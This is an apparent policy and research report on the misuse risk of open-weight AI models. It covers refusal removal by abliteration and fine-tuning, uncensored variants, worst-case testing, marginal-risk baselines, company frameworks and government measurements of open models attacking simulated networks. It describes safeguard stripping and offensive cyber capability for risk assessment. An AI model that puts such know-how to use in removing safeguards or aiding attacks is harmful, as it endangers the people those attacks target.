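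### How much ability a model loses

Removing refusals can damage a model's other abilities, because the same weights serve many purposes. If the damage were severe, uncensored variants would be much less dangerous than the models they come from.

The latest measurements mostly show small losses in capability. Young removed refusals from ten models with roughly 4 to 32 billion weights and compared 42 modified versions with their originals on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and coding. The average score changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points, and differences of one or two points are within the noise. In a separate trial, however, one adjusted method lowered the score of a Gemma model with 31 billion weights by 53 points on a coding test and by 21 points on average.

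The losses might have been small because the removal was incomplete. The 42 versions still refused 31.5% of harmful requests on average. But eight publicly available variants in the same study refused only 6.4%. On two newer models, the public variants refused far less than Young's own versions, and their ability changed little.

The method used to remove safeguards also affects how capable the model remains. When Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests, the quality of their answers to harmless trivia questions typically fell by 10 to 30 points, although their multiple-choice scores barely changed. Abliteration had almost no effect on quality. Larger models lost less quality from fine-tuning, so these losses offer the least protection with the most capable models. OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss shows that a skilled team can avoid most of the losses.

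Short tests can miss damage that matters in longer work. *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025) notes that mathematics scores are especially sensitive, because a small disturbance in an early step can spoil the final answer. A small early disturbance could also spoil the work of an AI agent that has to take dozens of actions in a row.

Tests of agents give mixed results. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, tested four models and an uncensored variant of each on 30 small security exercises. The variants of two Gemma 4 models succeeded more often than the originals (14.0% against 0.7%, and 10.7% against zero). The variant of a Qwen coding model did worse than the original (2.0% against 5.3%), and the variant of Llama 3.1 8B could not use its tools properly. The Gemma variants were also better at ordinary coding,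 so the lack of refusals cannot fully explain their higher success rates.

Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no consistent advantage either. The table shows how many tasks each version solved. They ran the first two sets themselves, and the last two rows come from an outside provider, which may have used different variants.

| Tasks | DeepSeek, unmodified | DeepSeek, uncensored | GLM, unmodified | GLM, uncensored |
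|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78 attacks on web applications | 17 | 14 | 23 | 23 |
| 120 CyberGym tasks | 17 | 19 | 22 | 36 |
| The same 78 attacks, outside provider | 42 | 31 | 29 | 33 |
| The same 120 tasks, outside provider | 64 | 62 | 69 | 56 |

In the researchers' own runs, only the GLM result on CyberGym passed their main statistical test, and the outside provider's runs showed the opposite result. In 41 cases across the wider study, an uncensored variant succeeded where the original failed. The researchers found no refusal by the original in any of these cases, but they examined only excerpts.

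A variant may therefore be better or worse than the original, so a developer cannot count on the removal of safeguards to damage the model enough to keep people safe. Some defences try to make this damage unavoidable because, as *A Few Steps Further* (2026) argues, a model that complies but is no longer useful does not meet an attacker's goal.

### Assessing a model as if it had no refusals

These results suggest that developers should base release decisions on what an open-weight model can do without its refusals. Removing refusals is cheap and usually leaves most of the model's ability intact. Testing the model as released can therefore be badly misleading. For example, gpt-oss scored zero on questions where its retrained version passed the expert baseline.

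Young tested five pairs of older and newer models and found no uniform trend toward newer models keeping more of their refusals. The newer model kept many more in one pair, but the result often depended on the removal method. A developer therefore can't assume that its newer models will resist removal better. Young also limited the effort spent on each model, so a more persistent person could remove more refusals.

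Refusal training is still useful under this rule, because plenty of people use the unmodified model, often through an app or a hosted service, and many would never look for a variant. For a teenager asking about self-harm, the refusals in the released version matter a great deal. A developer needs to test the model with its refusals to assess everyday safety, and without them to decide whether to publish the weights.

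An attacker can go beyond removing refusals and teach the model more. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (2026) reports that further training on harmless chemistry alone made open models more useful to an attacker.

In mid-2025 few developers appeared to follow the rule. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta said it had assessed chemical and biological risks but did not publish its methods or results, and DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluations for R1.

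### Whether worst-case tests overstate or understate the danger

One objection is that such tests overstate what real actors can do. Few criminals have a million dollars for computing, a leading laboratory's training system and expert data. Most would download a ready-made variant and get the erratic results seen in the agent tests. Making a working weapon also takes much more than written answers, and gpt-oss was weakest on the questions closest to laboratory work.

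This is a good reason not to read a worst-case score as a forecast. The score gives a rough upper limit on the model's ability, but expected harm also depends on how many people try and what else stops them. Still, the objection is weaker for gpt-oss than it looks. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and letting the model use a browser, both of which an ordinary developer could do. And if one well-funded group did the expensive part and published the result, nobody else would have to pay for it.

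The opposite objection is that testers miss what a determined attacker would find. Wallace and colleagues list limits of their work, including small training sets and simple supporting software. They also did not try to restore the biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. OpenAI describes its capture-the-flag scores as likely lower bounds. The supporting software alone may affect scores a great deal. In Zabihi and Pelaseyed's comparison, the unmodified GLM model solved 22 of the 120 CyberGym tasks in one set-up and 69 in another, though they could not confirm that both set-ups used exactly the same version of the model.

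Attackers can also try again when an attempt fails. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. Making that many attempts against a live system would be risky because someone might notice, but a well-funded group could feasibly make them in private when searching published code for flaws.

The second objection matters more for a release decision. A test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can't rule one out, because better methods, a larger budget or newer tools might reveal it after the developer has released weights it can't recall. A developer should therefore want a clear margin between its worst-case result and the level it considers unacceptable. OpenAI had one in cybersecurity, where no model could get through a simulated network unaided. Its margin in biology was thinner, because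 the retrained gpt-oss matched o3 on SecureBio's tests.

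## Marginal risk: what a release adds to the danger that exists already

A worst-case test shows roughly what someone could do with a new model, but not how much of that they could already do with a search engine, an older model or an uncensored variant. Marginal risk is the expected harm with a release minus the expected harm without it. Expected harm is an average weighted by probability, so a 10% chance of ten deaths counts the same as one certain death.

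Total risk, which some writers call absolute risk, is all the expected harm from a threat, whatever its source. The total risk from email fraud is high, but one more language model might hardly change it. Uplift is narrower than total or marginal risk. It is how much a tool raises an actor's chance of success at a task, or lowers the cost. The risk a tool adds also depends on how many people use it for the task, so a large uplift can add little risk if hardly anyone wants to do the task, and a slight uplift can add a great deal if a million fraudsters get it.

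Percentage increases can mislead. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths, and recommends stating the increase in absolute terms, such as extra deaths a year.

### A formula and an invented example

A simple formula for marginal risk has five terms:

marginal risk = (actors × share who try × change in their chance of success × harm per success) − harm that defenders prevent with the same model

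The actors are the people or groups who might want to cause this kind of harm. Uplift is the change in their probability of success. The formula subtracts the last term because defenders can use the model too, for example to find and repair a software flaw before an attacker exploits it.

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 1,000 actors might attempt some kind of attack and 1% of them try each year, or ten attempts. With the new model, each attempt has an 8% chance of success, so the expected number of successes is 0.8 a year. The table leaves out defenders.

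| Baseline | Chance of success without the release | Successes a year without it | Successes a year with it | Added by the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing uncensored variants | 5% | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Web search only | 2% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

The release adds about one success every three years if the baseline is the existing variants, and one every 20 months if the baseline is web search. Both rows use the same model, actors and total of 0.8. A developer that accepts at most 0.4 extra successes a year (one every 30 months) would publish the weights under the first baseline and withhold them under the second.

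The estimate of how much a release helps defenders should use the same baseline as the rest of the calculation. It should count only the prevented harm that defenders couldn't have prevented with the tools they already had.

The simple formula assumes that a release changes only the chance of success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a fuller one, which multiplies attempts, chance of success and harm per success for a world with the AI and for a world without it, then subtracts. This also accounts for a model that leads more people to try. If the new model in the example were so convenient that 2% of actors tried instead of 1%, there would be 1.6 successes a year, and the release would add 1.1 successes a year compared with the existing variants, instead of 0.3. This could matter a good deal for open-weight models, since 10a Labs concluded that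 the use of variants depends mostly on how easy they are to install.

Anterola and colleagues also break an attack into stages and multiply the chances of getting through each one. If only one group in a hundred can obtain the materials for a weapon, a model that raises the chance of a sound written plan from 50% to 100% raises the overall chance only from 0.5% to 1%. (These figures are invented too.)

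The paper's last adjustment is for the form of release. A model on a public API gets a multiplier of 1, a model with restricted access gets less than 1, and open weights possibly get more than 1. The multiplier for open weights matters most to a developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing it, but the paper rates the evidence for it as the weakest in the calculation.

### Which baseline to use

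*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two main baselines. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) adds human performance, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model as possible baselines.

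Existing uncensored variants belong in the baseline when a developer decides whether to publish a model, because they will still be available if the developer withholds it. It does not follow that the new release is harmless. A developer choosing between open weights and hosted access should compare the two directly and, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, allow for weaknesses in the hosted model's safeguards.

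A post-AI baseline rises with every release. Suppose an earlier model in the invented example had raised the chance of success from 2% to 5%. Its developer published it because the 0.3 successes it added each year were under the limit of 0.4. The new model raises the chance from 5% to 8%, which adds another 0.3 a year and is also under the limit. Together the two models add 0.6 successes a year, which is over the limit, although nobody decided to accept that much.

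The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this gradual build-up of risk a "boiling frog" scenario. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that developers must not justify an open-weight release by comparing it with their previous one, partly because nobody can withdraw the earlier models if the total risk turns out to be too high. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), developers use inconsistent baselines, so total risk could rise unnoticed.

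Some developers might also count models they expect rivals to publish soon. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that each company could then behave recklessly because it expects the others to.

The calculation gives the total danger that AI models have added if the baseline is fixed, and the effect of a single release if the baseline moves. A government watching the overall level of danger needs the first figure, and a developer should publish both. The extra work is modest because the estimate of harm with the new model is the same in both calculations.

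### Six steps for assessing a misuse risk

Kapoor and colleagues adapted a method from computer security to assess the marginal risk of open models. It has six steps, illustrated here with scam emails that a model personalises for each victim.

1. Threat identification: the analyst names the harm, the people who might cause it and how they would do so. Here, low-skilled fraudsters have a model write their emails.
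2. Existing risk: the analyst estimates how much harm such emails cause without open models.
3. Existing defences: email providers already scan messages and senders' traffic, and operating systems warn users about malware.
4. Evidence of marginal risk: the analyst looks for evidence that open models add to the harm despite those defences. A better-written email that the filters still catch adds little.
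5. Ease of defence: defenders will respond to a new threat, so the analyst considers how easily they could improve the filters, perhaps with AI.
6. Uncertainty and assumptions: the analyst states what the conclusion depends on, for instance that convincing emails were expensive to write before.

In early 2024 the researchers applied these steps to seven earlier studies, one for each kind of misuse. Only one study, on child sexual abuse material, completed all six steps. The table shows how each study did on the fourth step.

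| Misuse studied | Evidence of marginal risk | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised scam emails | None | No analysis of whether open models help emails get past existing defences |
| Malware | None | No comparison with web search or closed models |
| Disinformation | None | Showed that writing became cheaper, but ignored the cost of distribution |
| Biological attack | None | No comparison with information on the internet |
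| Voice-cloning scams | Partial | Little direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
| Sexual imagery without consent | Partial | No comparison with closed models or tools such as Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Full | None |

Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. It just doesn't show, by itself, that open models increase the risk. Some of the seven studies were not designed to measure that increase. Several of the paper's 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, and so had an interest in the outcome. But the paper gives reasons for every score, so readers can check them.

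The biology study, by MIT researchers, recommended avoiding the spread of model weights. Kapoor and colleagues contrast it with trials by RAND and OpenAI, in which people using the language models of the time did not find significantly more of the relevant information than people with only the internet.

Kapoor and colleagues also worked through two cases themselves. In the first, automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models to be low because attackers already had automated tools, there was no known case of malicious users succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same technology. They assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically. Their judgment is now nearly three years old, and in one test, current open models triggered known flaws in real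 programs in about half of the attempts. Anyone relying on the 2024 judgment would first have to repeat the fourth and fifth steps.

The framework also has limits that its designers acknowledge. It gives no way of weighing marginal risk against the benefits of openness, and it doesn't cover dangers that nobody has thought of yet. It also can't make model developers and social media platforms work together, even when it shows that they need to.

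### Abusive imagery and biological attack

Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in the second case, sexual imagery of real people made without their consent. People were making such images long before open image models existed, with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. One bot on Telegram produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women.

In August 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image model with open weights. Users easily got around its filters, and pornographic offshoots spread quickly. Open models let users train a version on pictures of a particular person, which older tools did not, and many run on a laptop or a phone.

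The evidence on child sexual abuse material is stronger still. The 2023 study that completed all six steps found that less than 1% of the material on forums dedicated to sharing it was photorealistic and computer-generated. Most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion family. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) and Casper and colleagues both report that altered open-weight image models have since become the most common tools for making such material with AI. This harms real children, because offenders can train a model on images of a child they have already abused, and moderators have to search through more and more lifelike fakes to find the children who need rescuing.

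Open image models are the most common tool, but that alone doesn't show that they add risk, because offenders might otherwise have used something else. But the older tools took more skill, and the developer of a closed model can enforce limits that users of an open one easily remove, so much of this material would probably not exist without open image models. This evidence applies to open image models as a group. One more model may add much less risk if offenders can already make what they want with the existing ones. Kapoor and colleagues note that people will keep misusing existing models even if future ones have strong safeguards. They consider it more practical to act against models tailored to make such images and against distribution of the images.

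Biological attacks have no comparable record of misuse, so estimates rest on expert judgment and on tests such as those OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind strengthened the safeguards on new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make a biological weapon. That was a reason for caution, but it doesn't give a probability. When Anterola and colleagues tried to apply their formula to biology, they found too little evidence to support a number.

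Almost every term in the formula is uncertain for biological attacks. The number of people who attempt one is small but unknown. Their chance of success depends on their laboratory skill, their access to materials, how well suppliers screen orders and the information they get from a model. The harm could range from none to a pandemic. The lack of a known attack using an open model is only weak reassurance, because capable models are recent and even a serious increase in risk might not produce an attack for years.

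### Objections to marginal risk

One common objection is that the probabilities are guesses. Even cybercrime, which happens every day, is hard to measure. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate of about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues describe their figures for attack volumes and success rates as illustrations.

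Defenders of the approach can reply that every release decision relies on such guesses, and that it is better to write them down. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from historical frequencies and case studies, has experts review each scenario, and then estimates what AI changes. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for scenarios such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small firms.

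Some of the unknowns also cancel out when two risks are compared. In the invented example, the release adds twice as much risk when measured against web search as when measured against existing variants, whether there are 1,000 actors or 50. A developer can therefore rank two ways of releasing a model without knowing how many people would try to misuse it, as long as the choice doesn't affect that number. The developer still can't tell whether the better option is safe enough, so the ranking answers only part of the objection.

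Expected deaths can understate the danger of a rare catastrophe. A one-in-a-million chance of ten million deaths works out to ten expected deaths. Nobody can check a probability that small against experience, and if the true chance is a hundred times higher, the expected toll is a thousand. A society that can cope with ten separate deaths might also never recover from one disaster that kills ten million.

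Using an absolute limit alongside marginal risk can deal with this. Laws in California and New York already single out events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends suspending a release whenever the model crosses a red line, such as one for biological threats. It also argues for stricter thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, since the developer can't add controls after release. But a red line works only if someone notices that a model has crossed it, and tests can miss dangerous abilities.

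People also disagree about who should have to prove their case. Kapoor and colleagues want policymakers to consider further intervention once research has shown a significant marginal risk, and to justify any heavy burden they place on open developers. When there is little evidence either way, that rule favours release. Critics want the developer to show that a release is safe, because a release can't be undone. Williams and colleagues observe that an airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax its safety measures by pointing to a competitor that had caused more deaths.

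The forum post *Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea that a developer should feel responsible only for what it adds to dangers that others are already creating. It imagines a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A second such laboratory would add almost a full percentage point, because each can have its own accident, so even a marginal risk calculation would count nearly all of its danger. Misuse can work differently, since an attacker may need only one capable model and gain little from a second. The analogy therefore doesn't refute marginal risk as a measure. But the post's author says in a reply to a reader that the main objection is to how institutions use the concept to justify unacceptable risks. That criticism applies to anyone who relies only on a moving baseline.

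Tse and colleagues propose a compromise on the burden of proof. A model more capable than the best closed models would need the most intensive testing and an outside audit, one at the same level would need standard tests, and one well below it would need only light checks. This would spare small developers a large expense. However, the tiers measure danger relative to the best closed models, which keep improving. If those models can already do serious harm, a model well below them might too, so the tiers are safe only in combination with fixed red lines. For the most severe harms, it seems fairer to put the burden of proof on the developer, who has the model first and makes the irreversible decision to release it.

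### How companies use marginal risk

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out when a model is too dangerous to release without extra protection. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Version examined | How it uses the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | May adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones |
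| Anthropic | May 2025 | Might lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security |
| Meta | February 2025 | Treats a model as critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models |
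| Amazon | February 2025 | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, such as web search |

Meta's test is the most permissive. Taken literally, it would not cover a model that raised attackers' chance of success from 5% to 8%, because some attacks would have succeeded anyway.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allows the change only if the company rigorously confirms what the rival has done, judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announces it publicly, and keeps its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. Before this version, according to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release any model that presented more than a medium risk.

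OpenAI now also uses a fixed baseline, which newer models can't raise. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, places a model in the second of three tiers for biological and chemical risk if the model gives novices meaningful help beyond what the tools available in 2021 provided. But the *Preparedness Framework* remains in force, so a rival's release can still affect which safeguards OpenAI requires.

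Anthropic and Google have since replaced the versions in the table. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company has also committed to assessing both overall and marginal risk in reports every three to six months, which makes a gradual rise in overall risk easier to notice.

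Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses reliably. A company would have to establish that a rival's model is dangerous and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. Companies struggle to assess even their own models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. Some harms, such as bad medical advice, also grow with the number of people exposed, so a second poorly protected model adds to the damage.

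The clauses may not protect a company in court either. Williams and colleagues compare the situation to that of a worker who gets a fatal disease after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would hold all the owners liable.

A rival's open-weight model is much easier to assess than a closed one because anyone can test it and its safeguards are known to be removable. It is therefore also the easiest model for a closed developer to cite when it wants to relax its own protections. The EU's code of practice for AI developers appears to allow comparison with open models for security measures, though Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether this extends to safety measures. An open-weight release can thus increase risk by leading other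 companies to relax the protections on their models, and an estimate that counts only misuse of the released model will miss this.

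## The argument that equivalent uncensored models are already available

Developers who publish a model's weights often argue that the danger already exists. If anyone can download an equally capable uncensored model, they say, withholding the new one deprives honest users of it and stops few people who would misuse it.

### The argument in four premises

1. An uncensored model that is about as capable at the harmful task is already available.
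2. The people likely to misuse the new model can get the existing one and run it.
3. The new model would not be a better starting point for people who modify models.
4. Nobody can recall the copies of the existing model.

If all four hold, releasing the new model adds almost no expected harm. Tse and colleagues agree with the main point, writing that a model adds minimal risk if it only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get.

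OpenAI relied partly on this argument when it released gpt-oss. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model of the time on questions about biological troubleshooting and hands-on know-how, and that DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well. Closed developers use similar reasoning about their safeguards. Williams and colleagues report that Anthropic, in its 2025 policy, justified its clause about less careful rivals by calling the extra risk "small". They also suspect a commercial motive, because safeguards take time and money.

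The argument is hard to reject when a new model is no more useful for causing harm than those already available. Suppose a university wants to publish a model with 8 billion parameters, and worst-case tests show that it is no better at any harmful task than a dozen uncensored variants of the same size, and no easier to run or retrain. Withholding it would deprive researchers of a useful tool and make no difference to a criminal. Many new models are like this, but the argument is much weaker for a model that is among the most capable.

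### Ability differs between generations

Most uncensored variants are small, so their number is weak evidence of whether any of them matches a new model. The right comparison is with the best open-weight model, censored or not, because removing its refusals takes little compute.

Models can gain new abilities within months. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a set of long cyberattack exercises, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models began to solve some of the exercises in early 2026, and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 did so that summer. The best uncensored variant available in December 2025 was therefore not equivalent to Kimi K3 for this kind of work.

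A closed model isn't equivalent to an open model of the same ability either, even if users can talk it out of its refusals. Saxe points out in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that if an attacker is discovered later, the provider's logs may expose their methods and targets. Saxe describes Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, as the first open model widely regarded as able to work through long tasks on its own, and it gave attackers that ability without a provider's logs.

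### Price and hardware decide who can run a model

Saxe estimates that GLM-5.2 needs eight H200s (Nvidia data-centre processors), or fewer after compression. Kimi K3 is larger, at 2.8 trillion weights according to TechInformed's *open weight ai model kimi k3 completes simulated network attack*. Even at four bits per weight, it needs 1.4 terabytes, more than the roughly 1.1 terabytes of memory on eight H200s. An intelligence service or a rich ransomware gang can pay for this hardware, but a lone fraudster probably can't.

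A very large model may be available to some of the actors of concern and not to others. If a new model with 30 billion weights matched its test scores, the two would look equivalent, but the smaller one would give the same ability to people who have only an ordinary desktop computer.

Someone without the hardware can rent access from a hosting company, but the company may monitor what they do. A reader of Saxe's article suggested that attackers had not taken up DeepSeek's V4 models in large numbers partly for this reason and partly because big models are hard to run. Saxe expects criminals to start hosting open models for one another, much as they already trade in malware and stolen passwords. If they do, a lack of hardware will stop fewer people from using these models.

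### A new release is raw material

The 10a Labs census showed that people who make uncensored variants move quickly to new base models. What someone can build on a model matters as much as what it does at release. Tse and colleagues make this point about DeepSeek R1, arguing that its better reasoning made misuse more practical because the model was still easy to jailbreak, and that later fine-tuning could weaken its protections further.

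Worst-case testing covers part of this, but a fair comparison would give the older model the same retraining, which OpenAI did not do for gpt-oss's rivals. Even that comparison would not show what models could do in combination. Williams and colleagues note that two models with slightly different strengths could do more harm together than either could alone, so a new model might add a capability that an existing variant lacks.

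Existing copies cannot be recalled, but they may become less dangerous. Once software makers have repaired the flaws that a 2026 model can find, that model is less useful to an attacker. The *International AI Safety Report* argues more broadly that better defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve. A stronger new model can undo some of that progress.

### Five steps of 20%

The moving-baseline objection is that the argument can be sound for each release and still lead to a large increase in danger. In an invented example, attackers who use the best open model succeed ten times a year. Five more releases follow, each only 20% more useful to attackers than the last.

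| Model | Successful attacks a year | Added by this release | Multiple of the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 10.0 | – | 1.00 |
| Release 1 | 12.0 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| Release 2 | 14.4 | 2.4 | 1.44 |
| Release 3 | 17.3 | 2.9 | 1.73 |
| Release 4 | 20.7 | 3.5 | 2.07 |
| Release 5 | 24.9 | 4.1 | 2.49 |

The last figure is 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5. A developer whose rule allows models up to 25% more dangerous than the best existing one would approve all five releases. Five releases might not take long, since Z.ai and Moonshot alone released four leading open models between June and November 2026.

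Limiting the absolute increase helps only a little. A limit of three extra attacks per release would block the fourth model, which adds 3.5. But its developer could publish a half-finished version first, adding about 1.6, and the full version a few weeks later, adding about 1.8. *Marginal risk is BS* describes this loophole, which lets a developer keep the same pace by taking smaller steps. A ceiling of 20 attacks in total would block the full version however many steps its developer took.

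However, a fixed standard of this kind could hold back a developer whose competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It acknowledges that a moving standard may allow "risk creep".

### Whether a developer answers only for its own step

A developer can reply that it controls only its own release. The developer of the fifth model in the example did not publish the other four, and withholding its own model would not remove them from anyone's computer.

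Regulators elsewhere compare new products with existing ones. Williams and colleagues mention a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. But that rule allows no increase in danger, however many times it is applied, whereas the developers in the example each allowed themselves another 20%.

Every developer can also give this reply at the same time. *Marginal risk is BS* describes ten hypothetical companies that each raise the risk by 1% in a month. Each can truthfully say that it added only 1%, though together they raise the total by about 10%. A reader of the post gave a starker example, about AI that might escape human control. Three developers each have an 80% chance of building such a system, and the first system built has a 10% chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.3%. If one developer drops out, it falls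 only to 86.4%, so each can say that its own contribution is under three percentage points, even though the chance would fall to zero if all three dropped out.

The reply is right that one company may achieve little by itself, especially if it is well behind the leaders. But that does not make the combined effect of all the companies' releases acceptable. The reply also does not apply to the developer of the best open model, whose release sets the baseline for everyone else. Williams and colleagues add that standards could collapse suddenly if one company's weakly protected model led several others to relax their safeguards at the same time. Preventing this would require a limit that binds all developers, which no single company can impose.

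### The AI Security Institute's July 2026 study

How fast the baseline moves depends largely on the capability gap, which is how many months the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023, published its first estimate of this gap for cyberattacks in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with older closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

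The first part of the study used 70 tasks, each testing a particular skill such as finding software flaws, attacking websites or breaking codes. Eighteen were suitable for someone with a technical background but little security experience, 25 for an apprentice, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and eight for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex at all four levels of difficulty. Both had come out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

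The second part used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack without help. The main range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. It kept up with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been a leading model for cyberattacks even when new.

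AISI concluded that the gap was 4 to 7 months. In internal tests, it had found a gap of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The open models were also much cheaper at their developers' advertised prices. The per-task figures below cover only tasks that both models solved every time.

| What AISI measured | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| One full run on a range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | about $46 (GLM-5.2) |
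| One full run on a range | about $85 (Opus 4.5 or 4.6) | $1.19 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |
| One narrow task | $15.17 (Opus 4.6) | $6.12 (GLM-5.2) |
| One narrow task | $12.50 (Opus 4.5) | $0.28 (DeepSeek V4-Pro) |

DeepSeek V4-Pro's $1.19 run is less of a bargain than it looks, because the model got less far. On the narrow tasks, though, it matched Opus 4.5, and an attacker could run it about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 attempt. An open model can therefore add to the danger even when a closed model is just as capable. AISI ran the open models through other companies, so the real costs may differ.

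AISI lists several limits of its study. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeded there might still fail against a well-protected company. AISI also had few ranges, and could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. It made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly. The study did not cover biology or any field other than hacking. AISI also warned that it could not predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

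### Later measurements

By December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November, had matched Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security (AISI, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). AISI judged that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held".

Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed an attack on a small corporate network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two, which is too close to rank them. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close to succeeding. Each successful attack by Kimi cost about $42. Kimi refused none of the tasks, although AISI had not modified it. The networks had no active defenders.

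Other estimates of the gap differ, partly because they count from different dates. The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch's index of cyber ability, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), though Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch counted back from October, but GLM-5.3 came out in August. Counting from one release to the other, as AISI does, gives four to five months, so the two organisations roughly agree.

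The gap is smaller for general ability, at least for the leading open model. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed models in early December and Amazon's open-weight Ergo 177 days behind. All these figures compare released models. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's head of security, told Axios that Chinese developers may well have better models they haven't released (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*).

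Even if open models stay the same number of months behind closed ones, the level of danger can change, because both keep improving. Neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Mythos 5 could complete Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that these two newer closed models solved it in every run they completed, with their cyber safeguards switched off. If OpenAI published the weights of either one today, the argument that an equivalent is already available would not apply. That may soon change, since Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to reach the level of today's best closed models in 2027.

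### What withholding a model buys

If other developers will publish an equally capable model in a few months, withholding one mainly delays access to that capability. AISI calls the gap "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers have equally good open ones.

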